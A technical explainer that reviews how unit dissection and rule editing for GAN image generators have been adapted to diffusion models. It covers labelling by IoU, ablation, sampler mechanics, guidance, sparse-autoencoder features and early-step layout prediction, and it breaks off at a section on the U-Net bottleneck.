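# Unit dissection and rule editing in diffusion models: how methods built for GANs were adapted

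## What did unit dissection do in GANs, and what is different about a diffusion model?

Unit dissection is a method for finding out what individual parts of an image-generating neural network do. A network that generates pictures of churches receives no list of objects during training, yet its pictures contain trees, doors and windows, mostly in sensible places. Dissection searches the network for single components whose activity follows one kind of object across many images. Researchers then test these components by switching them off or on and measuring what changes in the picture. Rule editing, a related technique, alters the network's weights (the numbers set during training), which changes every image it generates afterwards.

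Unit dissection and rule editing both come from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the late 2010s. Diffusion models have since overtaken GANs, and *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the dominant approach to high-fidelity synthesis. A GAN produces an image in a single run through its network, while a diffusion model runs its network repeatedly on a picture that gradually becomes clearer. Most of the difficulty in adapting dissection to diffusion models comes from this repetition.

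### A generator that works in one pass

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns z, a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training, only the generator is used to make images, and the same z always produces the same image.

The generator in the dissection experiments was mostly the Progressive GAN, a model with 15 convolutional layers and an output of 256 by 256 pixels. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, give its dimensions. The first layers work on a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 512 channels, and the grid doubles in width and height from one group of layers to the next. The fourth layer has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid; the fourteenth has 32 channels at full resolution, and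 the last one mixes these into red, green and blue. A channel is one map of numbers over the grid, and each channel counts as one unit. (In a feed-forward layer, where every grid position or image patch goes through the same set of neurons, a unit is one neuron.)

The original study of such generators came two years earlier. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, cut the generator in two at a chosen layer. If r stands for the output of that layer, h for all the layers up to it and f for all the layers after it, then

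r = h(z) and x = f(r).

The second half, f, receives only r, so r must contain all the information about the finished image x, including whether it has a tree and where. Bau and colleagues therefore asked how r represents the tree, and specifically whether the tree depends on a small set of units while the hundreds of others hardly matter to it.

### Labelling the units

The labelling needs a sample of generated images and, for each image, the map of every unit in the layer. A map of 8 by 8 numbers is much coarser than the picture, so the first operation enlarges it to image size. The second applies a threshold t: positions where the unit exceeds t count as active, all others as inactive. Meanwhile a separate segmentation network, which other researchers had trained on scenes with human labels, marks the pixels of each object class in the same image. It covers 336 classes of object, 29 parts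 of large objects and 25 materials. The score for unit u and class c is then the intersection over union,

IoU(u, c) = |A ∩ S| / |A ∪ S|,

where A is the region in which the unit is active and S the region that the segmentation network assigns to the class, with numerator and denominator each averaged over many random vectors z. A perfect match scores 1. Two regions of equal size that share half their area score one third.

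The result depends on the threshold t, which the two papers set differently. The 2018 paper chose a separate t for each pair of unit and class, using held-out images to find the value that maximised the ratio of the two masks' mutual information to their joint entropy. The 2020 paper set t so that a unit counted as active in the top 1 percent of its values. In both papers, each unit takes the label of the class with the highest IoU.

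In a generator of dining rooms, unit 65 of the third layer matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables had different colours, materials, shapes and viewpoints, so the unit was not matching a fixed pattern of pixels. In a generator of living rooms, unit 37 of the fourth layer matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. Bau and colleagues found that 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 of 512 matched sofas. The first convolutional layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and from layer 10 onwards units matched materials, edges and colours.

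An IoU of 0.34 is a loose fit, and the cut-off for labeling a unit was far lower, at 0.05 in one paper and 0.04 in the other. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects to such loose matching in an older version of the method for image classifiers. There, the best examples reached about 0.30, the cut-off of 0.04 had no stated justification, and as many as 37 units shared the label "airplane". The scores and cut-offs for GANs are similar, so the objection applies to them too.

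Some of the poor fit comes from low resolution. On an 8 by 8 grid, each position covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to trace the outline of a chair. To compare their labels with people's, Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe in a word or two what the most active image regions had in common for each of the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the answers agreed. Dissection gave 154 of those a confident label, and most raters accepted the label as accurate in 149 cases. This is good evidence for the labels of units that people can interpret, but it doesn't show what the other 311 units do. The comparison also revealed a unit for the white letterbox bars above and below some pictures, which dissection could not name because the segmentation network had no class for them.

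Freiesleben's other, more fundamental objection is that a unit may be active in the same places as an object and still play no part in producing it. On this view, a component represents a concept only if it is active along with the concept and also has its function, so that removing the component removes the concept from what the network does. Freiesleben singles out GAN dissection as a step in the right direction because it also tests function.

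### Switching units off and on

For that test, the experimenter chooses a set of units U and a set of grid positions P, computes r as usual, overwrites the values of U at P, and lets the second half of the generator finish the image. Ablation sets the values to zero. Insertion sets them to a constant k, the average activation of those units at places where the class does appear. If x₋ is the image after ablation and x₊ the image after insertion, the average causal effect of U on class c is

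δ(U → c) = E[s(x₊)] − E[s(x₋)],

where s marks the presence of the class at P according to the segmentation network and E averages over images and positions. Bau and colleagues divided s by the class's ordinary frequency, so that rare doors and common walls come out on the same scale.

Objects usually depend on several units, and finding the right set is hard because there are more than 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units from 512. Instead of either including or excluding each unit, the 2018 study gave it a coefficient α between 0 and 1. Ablation then multiplies the unit by 1 − α, and insertion moves it a fraction α of the way towards k. The coefficients started in proportion to each unit's IoU, and gradient descent adjusted them together to raise the average causal effect, with a penalty for large values. The 20 units with the highest coefficients formed the set. The 2020 study simply used the 20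 units with the highest IoU.

Using that shorter route, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most tree-specific units from the fourth layer of a generator of church exteriors. Over 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them. The generator had apparently computed parts of the building that the trees would have hidden. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so these units were an important cause of trees but not the only one. Similarly, a threshold on the activity of a window unit in the kitchen generator predicts with 78.2 percent accuracy whether the picture will contain a large window, but large windows also appear when the unit is inactive.

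Another experiment tested whether ablating units associated with visible artifacts would improve the images. A person picked out 20 such units in about ten minutes by looking at the ten images that activated each unit most. Image quality was measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are closer. On images that strongly activated the faulty units, ablating those units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17, which rules out that any small ablation would have helped. Human judges preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4 percent of the time, against 49.9 percent for the random ablation. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), the record of a talk on the same work, gives different FID values for this experiment (52.87 before and 32.11 after),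 but the relative improvement is again a little under 40 percent.

Some objects were harder to remove. In a generator of conference rooms, turning off 20 units per object type erased most people, curtains and windows, but only shrank tables and chairs. Windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. Bau and colleagues suspect that removal is difficult when nearly all the training images contain the object, as with chairs in conference rooms.

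Insertion was limited in a different way, by where the object was placed. Activating 20 door units in a church picture added a door whose size, style and orientation suited the building. This worked best where there was already a window. The same values at the same layer produced almost nothing on a tree or in the sky. Bau and colleagues traced the change through the network and found that it increased up to the twelfth layer and had a much weaker effect on the final features near trees and sky. So later layers can suppress a change made earlier, even in a single pass.

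These experiments depend on the generator's simple structure more than their descriptions suggest. Each unit has exactly one map per image, so "the activation of the tree unit in this picture" is unambiguous. That map affects the pixels through a single pass through the remaining layers. Because z and the other units keep their values between the two runs, any difference between the pictures is due to the intervention. The later work on rewriting a GAN's weights started from the same layered structure.

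### Generating an image by removing noise

A diffusion model learns to clean up noisy images. In the formulation of Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, training takes a real image y and adds Gaussian noise n with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The network, known as the denoiser and written D, receives the noisy image x = y + n together with the value of σ. Training minimises the average of

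‖D(y + n; σ) − y‖²,

the squared difference between the network's answer and the original image, over many images and noise levels. The answer D(x; σ) is the clean prediction.

The clean prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the images that could lie behind the noise. This affects every method built on clean predictions. At very high noise, many different images are possible, and the best prediction approaches the mean of the whole training set, which looks like a blur. As σ falls, fewer images remain possible and the prediction sharpens.

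Generation starts from pure noise at a large σ and lowers it in stages to zero. At each stage the sampler (the procedure that applies the updates) runs the denoiser and moves the image a little towards the clean prediction. In the simplest deterministic version the update from noise level σᵢ to the next lower level σᵢ₊₁ is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (σᵢ₊₁ − σᵢ) · (xᵢ − D(xᵢ; σᵢ)) / σᵢ.

A rearrangement makes it easier to read:

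xᵢ₊₁ = (σᵢ₊₁/σᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − σᵢ₊₁/σᵢ) · D(xᵢ; σᵢ).

The new image is a weighted average of the old one and the clean prediction. If the noise level drops from 10 to 8, the new image is 80 percent old image and 20 percent clean prediction. Dropping straight to zero would leave only the clean prediction. A clean prediction made from pure noise is a blur, so the ordinary sampler takes many small steps.

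A denoising step is one run of the denoiser with one such update. Early steps occur at high noise and late steps at low noise. *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a 2025 monograph, contrasts older generators, which map noise directly to data, with diffusion models, which refine coarse structures into fine details step by step. This refinement is uneven across noise levels. For an ideal denoiser on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Karras and colleagues found that the clean prediction changed mostly within a fairly narrow band of σ.

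The update also gives the immediate effect of an intervention. If ablating a unit during the step from 10 to 8 changes the clean prediction by Δ, the next image differs by 0.2 · Δ. Unlike a GAN, which runs each layer only once per image, the diffusion model then feeds the changed image back into the denoiser. All units compute new activations from it, and the following steps may enlarge the difference or undo it.

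Many networks output an estimate of the noise, ε̂, instead of the clean image. Either can be computed from the other, since D = x − σ · ε̂ in the notation above. According to Mao and colleagues, the original denoising diffusion model of 2020 (DDPM) took 1,000 steps, and later deterministic samplers such as DDIM need tens. Better numerical methods make each step more accurate, but the second-order sampler that Karras and colleagues recommend runs the network a second time to correct nearly every update. Stochastic samplers add fresh noise along the way, so comparing an image with and without an ablation is fair only if both runs use the same noise throughout. With a deterministic sampler, the two runs only need the same starting noise, because no more is added.

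### What is inside the denoiser

Running a large network dozens of times on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced a way to reduce it, which is used in Stable Diffusion, the family of open models behind much of the interpretability work. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array called the latent, the whole diffusion process runs on the latent, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. With a compression factor of 8, an image 512 pixels wide becomes a latent 64 positions wide. Factors from 4 to 16 worked best in tests ranging from 1 to 32. For dissection, the decoder adds another network between a unit and the image, but it runs only once, at the end.

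The denoiser in these models was at first a U-Net. Its first half reduces the resolution in stages down to the bottleneck, the layer with the smallest grid, and its second half restores the original size. Skip connections carry feature maps from the first half to layers of the same resolution in the second, so fine detail can bypass the bottleneck. The network also takes the noise level as input. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), each residual block in Stable Diffusion 1 adds to its features a vector that encodes the current step. A unit with fixed weights therefore works under different conditions at every step.

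GAN dissection started from the premise that a layer r contains everything about the image, because the later layers, f, receive nothing else. Skip connections break this premise. In a U-Net, the layers after a given layer also receive feature maps through the skip connections, as well as the encoded noise level and the prompt. The next image also depends directly on the old xᵢ, because the update keeps most of it. Setting a bottleneck unit to zero therefore doesn't block information that reaches the next image by these other routes.

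The prompt comes in through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per word or piece of a word. At a cross-attention layer, learned matrices produce a query from the features at each image position, and a key and a value from each text vector. If Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V.

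For each position, the product QKᵀ compares the query with the key of every word. The softmax turns these comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer returns the weighted average of the words' value vectors. A position with a large weight on "dog" receives mostly the value vector for "dog". The weights of one word over all positions form a map of where that word influences the image. GAN dissection had no such maps because the scene generators it studied took no text. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the U-Net of Stable Diffusion has about 860 million parameters and uses cross-attention at several resolutions, and the text encoder has 123 million parameters.

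Prompts steer weakly unless the sampler exaggerates them, and the usual way to do this doubles the work. During training, Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, occasionally replaced the condition (for them a class label, in later models a prompt) with an empty token, so that a single network learned to denoise with and without it. At each step of generation they ran the network both ways and combined the two noise estimates:

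ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(with prompt) − w · ε̂(without prompt).

At w = 0 this is the ordinary conditional model. Larger values of w push the image further in the direction that the prompt moves the estimate, and they reduce variety across images.

With guidance, the effect of an ablation depends on which pass is ablated. Suppose zeroing a unit shifts the estimates with and without the prompt by the same amount δ. Ablating it in both passes shifts the guided estimate by (1 + w)δ − wδ = δ. Ablating it only in the pass with the prompt shifts the guided estimate by (1 + w)δ, which is 5δ at w = 4, and ablating it only in the pass without the prompt shifts it by −wδ, or −4δ. Real units will not affect the two passes equally, but results can still differ by a factor of this size depending on which passes were changed, so a report that omits this is incomplete.

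Most newer diffusion models no longer use a U-Net. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) split the latent into patches and processed them with a transformer, the architecture used in language models. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the best result up to then. In 2025, *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* reported that transformers had replaced the U-Net as the backbone of advanced diffusion models. In the standard design, the number of patches stays the same from the first layer to the last, so there is no bottleneck. Each feed-forward neuron still has one value per patch, and those values form a map. Text can enter in several ways. PixArt-α, an early text-to-image transformer, kept cross-attention, while the later MMDiT design processes words and patches in one joint attention operation, with separate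 parameters for each. Methods that rely on a bottleneck or on separate cross-attention layers must be applied elsewhere in models that lack them.

Distillation has made some diffusion models more like GANs again. It trains a student network to do in a few steps what its teacher does in many. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) trained such students from Stable Diffusion and its larger successor SDXL, partly with a discriminator, as in a GAN. The students can produce an image in a single step, and the larger one outperformed SDXL when it used four steps and SDXL used 50. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) did the same for the transformer of Stable Diffusion 3 and matched the teacher's image quality in four steps. Other students learn to reproduce the effect of guidance without a separate pass. Using few steps no longer has to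 make images worse. Mao and colleagues list a one-step student with an FID of 1.45 on ImageNet at 256 by 256, well below the 2.27 of the many-step model of 2022. In a one-step student without separate guidance passes, every unit again has one map per image, although any skip connections still bypass the unit.

### Counting the maps of one unit

A diffusion model without distillation commonly uses 50 denoising steps with guidance. Each step runs the network twice, so a single unit produces 100 activation maps per image, while a unit in a GAN produces one. Neighbouring maps are often similar. Mao and colleagues describe methods such as DeepCache, which saves time by reusing a U-Net's deep features at an adjacent step. But the first map comes from almost pure noise and the last from an almost finished picture, so the unit may not respond to the same object in both.

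In a GAN, ablating a unit is fully specified once the layer and the positions are fixed. In the 50-step diffusion model, the experimenter also has to choose the steps and the pass in which to ablate it. Even if the ablation is limited to one unbroken run of steps, there are 1,275 possible runs. For each run, the experimenter can change the pass with the prompt, the pass without it, or both, which gives 3,825 different experiments on the same unit and image.

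## Can the features of a diffusion model be labelled by matching them to image segments?

Dissection labels a unit by how well its activity overlaps with a segmented object. In a GAN, the activation and the picture come from the same pass, but in a diffusion model the activation comes from one noisy step out of many, and the object may not become visible until much later. The first evidence that a denoiser's features still match objects in the image came from research on using those features to segment photographs, rather than from research on how the denoiser generates images.

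### Reading object classes with a trained classifier

Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, took U-Nets already trained to generate horses or faces. They added a chosen amount of noise to a real photograph, ran the denoiser once, and kept the feature maps from one of the 18 blocks in its second half, the decoder. They enlarged these maps to image size, so that each pixel had its own list of activations, and trained a small neural network to predict the pixel's class from that list. They trained it on 20 photographs in which people had assigned each pixel to one of 21 classes (for horses) or 34 (for faces), tested it on 20 others, and scored it by the mean IoU over classes.

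Blocks in the middle of the decoder gave the best predictions at every noise level. Predictions were good at low noise and poor at high noise, and large objects became recognisable at higher noise than small ones. Deeper blocks, which have coarse grids, did better on large objects, and shallower blocks on small ones.

To build a practical segmenter, Baranchuk and colleagues concatenated the activations of five blocks at three low noise levels, which gave 8,448 numbers per pixel. The segmenter's mean IoU was 65.0 percent on horses and 49.4 percent on bedrooms, compared with 45.4 and 31.3 percent for DatasetGAN, a similar method using GAN features. Part of this gap came from the training images, which were real photographs for the diffusion method and generated images for DatasetGAN. When the diffusion method learned from GAN images, as DatasetGAN did, it still reached 60.0 and 43.3 percent.

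So the features, taken together, contain a lot of information about object classes. But a classifier with 8,448 inputs can add up thousands of weak cues, so its success doesn't mean that any single channel tracks saddles or pillows. The classifier was also trained on the class labels, whereas dissection uses labels only to name a map that the generator has already computed. Bau and colleagues made this distinction when they described dissection as interpreting the network directly "rather than training an auxiliary model".

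Two results somewhat strengthen the classifier evidence, though neither identifies an individual unit. Doubling the width or depth of the classifier changed the scores by at most 0.2 points, so the information does not seem to need elaborate decoding. When Baranchuk and colleagues sorted the pixels into five groups by the similarity of their activations, without using labels, the groups from the middle blocks often covered whole objects or parts.

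### What single channels respond to

For evidence about raw channels, the closest study is by Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*. They trained a small U-Net, with about 13 million parameters, on ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, without class labels or text. Its middle block has 512 channels. They averaged each channel over all grid positions and measured how many channels were active for an image with the participation ratio,

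PR(a) = (Σ aᵢ)² / (d · Σ aᵢ²),

where a is the list of d channel averages, none of them negative. If m channels are equally active and the rest are silent, the ratio is m/d. In the middle block it was roughly 0.2 to 0.3, which corresponds to between 100 and 150 active channels per image. That is a minority, though hardly a handful.

The same formula, applied to one channel across some 50,000 images, measures how selective the channel is. The channels fell into two groups: common channels, which responded to most images and probably capture properties such as brightness or overall structure, and specialised channels, which responded to only a small share. One specialised channel responded most to images of dog faces and another to images of a bird on a branch, the kind of channel dissection is meant to find. The list of averages also kept nearly the same direction over a wide range of noise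 levels, although it collapsed when there was almost no noise to remove. A label that fits a channel at one step may therefore fit it at others.

Other specialised channels would be hard to label with a segmenter. One responded to pictures with left-right symmetry, and another to cylindrical objects that filled the frame. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues clustered the images by their channel averages, dogs were grouped by pose instead of breed, and cars by the direction they faced. Even when the clustering started from the centres of ImageNet's classes, the groups drifted away from those classes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that object identity does not help a network remove noise. However, their network is tiny and has no attention layers, and a model trained on captions may well be more sensitive to named objects. Averaging each channel over positions also discards its spatial map,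 so the study doesn't measure overlap with segments.

### Labelling sparse features by overlap

The fullest adaptation of the labelling procedure uses sparse features instead of channels. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) applied it to Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 50 deterministic steps and classifier-free guidance. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a sparse feature, and its strengths across the grid positions form a map, just as a channel's activations do.

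Tinaz and colleagues recorded activations from three cross-attention blocks: the one at the bottleneck, on an 8 by 8 grid, and one on either side of it, on 16 by 16 grids. They kept only what each block adds to its input, which is 1,280 numbers per position. They did this at the first, middle and last steps, for the guidance passes with and without the prompt, and trained a separate autoencoder for each of the 18 combinations of block, step and pass. Each autoencoder learned 5,120 features from the activations of 200,000 prompts and allowed 10 or 20 features to be active at any position. Using separate autoencoders avoids assuming that a feature keeps its meaning throughout generation, but it also means that features from different steps are not directly comparable. To follow a concept from step to step, they had to match features whose labels had similar meanings.

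To label the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 new prompts and saved the feature maps. They annotated each finished image with three existing vision models. RAM listed the objects, Grounding DINO located each one, and SAM traced its outline as a mask. The researchers then rescaled every feature map to run from 0 to 1 and counted positions above 0.1 as active. If the IoU of the active region and an object's mask exceeded 0.5, they added the object's name to the feature's list.

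A small example shows how the rule works. Suppose a feature has these rescaled activations on a grid of 4 by 4:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| **3** | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

A dog covers the four central positions B2, C2, B3 and C3. The feature's activation exceeds 0.1 at seven positions, including all four of the dog's. The intersection is 4 and the union is 7, so the IoU is 4/7, or 0.57, and the feature receives the label "dog". With an activation threshold of 0.5, only the four central positions would count as active and the IoU would be 1. If the segmenter misses the lower half of the dog, the IoU at the original threshold of 0.1 falls to 2/7, or 0.29, and the feature gets no label, even though the feature itself has not changed.

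The names come from an open vocabulary instead of a fixed list of classes, and one feature can have several. One feature's list contained "field", "grass", "lawn", "golf course" and "football field", while another feature had only "tree". Bau and colleagues averaged the overlap over many images and kept only the best class. Tinaz and colleagues describe a rule that is applied to each image separately, so with 40,000 images there are many chances for a feature to be given a name by accident.

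### Predicting the layout from the first step

Tinaz and colleagues then used the labels to predict where objects would appear. At each grid position, they took the labels of the most active features, converted them to Word2Vec embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings) and averaged the embeddings. To find the church in "a church by a lake", they compared the embedding of "church" with the average at each position. The positions where the similarity exceeded a threshold formed the predicted mask.

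They tested this on 5,000 prompts they had not used to train the autoencoders or label the features. For every noun whose object the vision models found in the finished image, they computed the IoU of the predicted mask and the actual one. Features from the bottleneck at the first step gave a mean IoU of about 0.26, even though the clean prediction at that step shows no recognisable trace of the scene. The score was much higher by the middle step and hardly rose after that. At the last step, the predicted mask of a church left out its doors and windows, presumably because more specific features represented those parts by then.

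The score of 0.26 is hard to interpret because Tinaz and colleagues don't compare it with simple guesses that ignore the features. A mask that covers the whole image has an IoU equal to the object's share of the image, so it would also score 0.26 if the object filled 26 percent of the image. A guess could also use position, since photographs tend to have their subject near the centre and the sky at the top. Comparing the score with such guesses would show how much the features contribute. The test also considers only objects that appear in the image, so it measures how well the features locate an object but not how well they detect whether it is present.

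The result seems to contradict Baranchuk and colleagues, who found features at high noise nearly useless. They argued that the global structure of a sample has not yet emerged at those steps. Part of the reason may be that they added noise to an existing photograph, and heavy noise hides the photograph from any classifier. When a deterministic sampler generates an image, by contrast, the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the result, so the first activations can in principle predict it. *Consistent Image Layout Editing with Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that the starting noise carries layout information, and that some draws of noise make a requested layout harder to achieve.

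Newer models behave similarly. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows the main directions of variation in the features of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 as colours. Objects and their arrangement are recognisable after roughly 20 to 30 percent of the denoising process, long before the details are. Stable Diffusion 3.5 is a transformer, so this early layout doesn't depend on a U-Net.

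Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) ran a more thorough test, with controls, in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At step 6 of 28, it answered more accurately than a vision-language model that was given the diffusion model's prediction of the clean image at the same step. Its accuracy was consistently low when it received no activations or those of a different image, so typical compositions alone can't explain the right answers. It could already answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint at step 6 and improved only slightly on these later, whereas its answers about textures, clothing and colours improved substantially. However, the language model was trained on about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs, while the vision-language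 model had no comparable training on blurred images, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Like the pixel classifier of 2021, the test also shows only what the activations contain collectively.

### What a label depends on

The thresholds in the Stable Diffusion study are hard to compare with those in earlier dissection work, though they look much stricter. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the original procedure for image classifiers, in which a channel counts as active where its value is in its top 0.5 percent across the dataset, and gets a label if its IoU with a class is above 0.04. If a class covers 10 percent of all pixels, its IoU with the channel can't exceed 0.005/0.1, or 0.05, even if the channel is active only within that class. The low cut-off was partly a consequence of this narrow definition of "active".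 Tinaz and colleagues count any position above a tenth of the maximum as active and compute the overlap within single images, where an IoU above 0.5 is attainable. *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced the original procedure, already noted that the cut-off determines how many units count as detectors.

IoU is a reasonable choice of score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examined 18 ways of scoring how well a label fits a unit, with sanity tests for missing labels and extra labels. IoU passed both tests, while recall and AUC, two popular alternatives, did not. However, correlation and two other scores did better than IoU on units whose correct label is known.

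Errors in the annotated masks matter more at late steps. Tinaz and colleagues found that at the last step their predicted masks were often more accurate than the annotations used to grade them. Annotation errors may therefore be part of the reason the scores level off after the middle step. A segmenter also limits which labels are possible, as the letterbox unit in the living-room GAN showed. A segmenter with an open vocabulary reduces this problem for objects, but there is still no mask for a property such as symmetric composition.

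The coarse grid also restricts the labels. In a picture 512 pixels wide, one bottleneck position covers 64 by 64 pixels. If the map is enlarged so that each position becomes a uniform square, an object with less than half the area of that square (about 45 by 45 pixels) cannot reach an IoU of 0.5, however precisely the feature locates it. This fits the finding that the bottleneck gave the least accurate masks and the block just after it the most accurate ones.

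Namekata, Sabour and colleagues (2024), in *EmerDiff*, obtained detailed outlines at 512 by 512 pixels despite the coarse grid. They grouped the positions of a 16 by 16 layer in Stable Diffusion v1.4 by similarity, then shifted the activations of one group at a time up and down during a single step and recorded which output pixels changed. These pixels mostly belonged to the same object or region, so the outlines could be drawn by assigning each pixel to the group that affected it most. A coarse map can thus correspond to a sharply outlined object, though simply enlarging the map would not show this. However, their method labels regions of one image, not features across images.

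The meaning of a label depends on the step at which the activation is recorded, because the mask comes from the finished image and the activation from an earlier, noisier one. A feature labelled "grass" at the first step is active where grass will later appear, while one labelled "grass" at the last step is active where grass already is. The early labels are also less consistent. Tinaz and colleagues measured cohesion, which is how close the names on a feature's list lie to their average meaning. It rose from 0.588 at the first step to 0.639 at the middle and 0.664 at the end. Different features also became less alike. These changes are small compared with the variation between features, which has a standard deviation of about 0.17.

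Some features were active only in a certain corner or along one edge, whatever the image showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder uses them to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful features. A feature that is always active along the top edge would overlap with the sky in many landscapes and could easily be labelled "sky". It would even help predict where the sky appears, despite containing no information about the particular image.

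Overlap is only a correlation, even when the IoU is high, so Freiesleben's objection that a unit may play no part in producing the object applies here too. Freiesleben also describes a control from work on classifiers, in which researchers mixed the channels by a rotation and found that their alignment with concepts decreased. This suggests that the alignment is particular to the original channels, and the same control would be informative for sparse features. Tinaz and colleagues acknowledge that their labels and layout predictions are only correlational. Their separate editing experiments give another reason for caution, because edits to such features moved objects at the first step but failed at the middle one, where the features predicted the layout far better.

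### Labels from whole images and named concepts

Features can also be labelled by matching them with whole images. This was the only option for Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) in *Revelio*, because they averaged the activations of Stable Diffusion 1.5 over all positions before training their autoencoders, which left their features without maps. They ran labelled photographs through the model with an empty prompt and found the ten images that activated each feature most. The less the class labels of those ten images varied, the "purer" the feature. On a dataset of pet breeds, the second stage of the decoder had the purest features, with an average standard deviation of 8.59 against 9.48 at the bottleneck. On Caltech-101, whose classes are as different as ships and elephants, the bottleneck had much purer features, with 9.35 against 21.33. The best noise level was very low for breeds and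 somewhat higher for Caltech-101.

The measure is flawed because it treats class numbers as quantities, although the numbering is arbitrary. A feature that mixes breeds 3 and 4 appears purer than one that mixes breeds 3 and 30. If the 37 breeds are numbered consecutively, random labels would have a standard deviation of about 10.7, so even the best result for pets is only moderately better than chance. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4o to grade the features, and it rated 47 percent in the second decoder stage as fine-grained, compared with 25 percent at the bottleneck. They consider these grades noisy and sensitive to the wording of the instructions. A trained classifier also identified breeds more accurately from the decoder stage (88.61 percent) than from the bottleneck (69.97 percent).

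All these methods start with a feature and assign it a name. The reverse search is more useful for removing or adding a given concept. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, starts with an object name and uses SAM 3, a newer text-prompted segmentation model, to mark the object in each image. A grid position counts as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the mask. Baker ranks the sparse features by how much larger their share of the total activation is on this object than on others, then keeps the smallest set from which a linear classifier can tell object from background with at least 95 percent of the accuracy it reaches with all the features. Object and background come from the same images, so differences in style or prompt can't explain the result. Baker runs the diffusion model, SDXL-Turbo, in a single step, which removes the gap in time between the activation and the finished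 image.

Human labels for whole images can replace masks for concepts that have no clear outline. *D-Scope* (2026) uses such labels to find a feature for nudity in a diffusion transformer. For each feature, it scores an image by the average of the feature's strongest responses. It then selects the feature whose scores best separate images with nudity from those without, and tests that feature on new images. It measures separation with a form of AUC, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* advises against using on its own.

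In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train the link between features and concepts. Their autoencoder splits the bottleneck activations of a face generator into 65,536 features. For each concept, such as "smiling", they then train a linear map from the feature values to a change in the activations. Training favours changes that bring the resulting image closer to a text description of the concept while keeping the rest of the image similar. They treat the features with the largest weights in this map as the concept's features. The method uses no mask, so it can handle attributes such as "young" that don't correspond to a particular region of the image.

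As a check, He and colleagues trained classifiers on only the selected features, with equal numbers of images with and without the attribute, so that guessing would be right half the time:

| Attribute | Accuracy with 1 feature | Accuracy with 16 features |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.671 | 0.993 |
| No beard | 0.757 | 0.929 |
| Blond hair | 0.677 | 0.938 |
| Young | 0.655 | 0.855 |
| Big nose | 0.675 | 0.818 |

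A single feature misclassifies about a third of the faces for most attributes, which is weak support for calling it "the smiling feature". Using sixteen features is much more accurate, but the accuracies for "young" and "big nose" are still well below 0.93, which the paper's text reports exceeding for all five attributes.

He and colleagues also tested the top feature for each attribute by intervening on it. For smiling, the intervention changed the target attribute on average 4.5 times as much as unrelated ones, compared with 3.4 times for the best competing method, though results varied widely between images. But the intervention passes the feature through the linear map, which He and colleagues had trained to produce smiles. The experiment therefore shows that the feature and the map together can make a face smile, but not that the generator itself uses the feature for smiling.

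## Does the U-Net bottleneck work like a GAN's latent space?

He and colleagues edited faces by changing the activations at a U-Net's bottleneck. Researchers had been using this layer for edits since 2022, when they were looking for something in diffusion models that would work like a GAN's latent space.

In a GAN, differences between input vectors z often correspond to meaningful changes in the image. For example, you can make a face smile by adding to its vector the average vector of smiling faces minus the average vector of unsmiling ones. Real photographs are harder to edit this way because you first have to find a z that reproduces the photograph, and the match is often poor.

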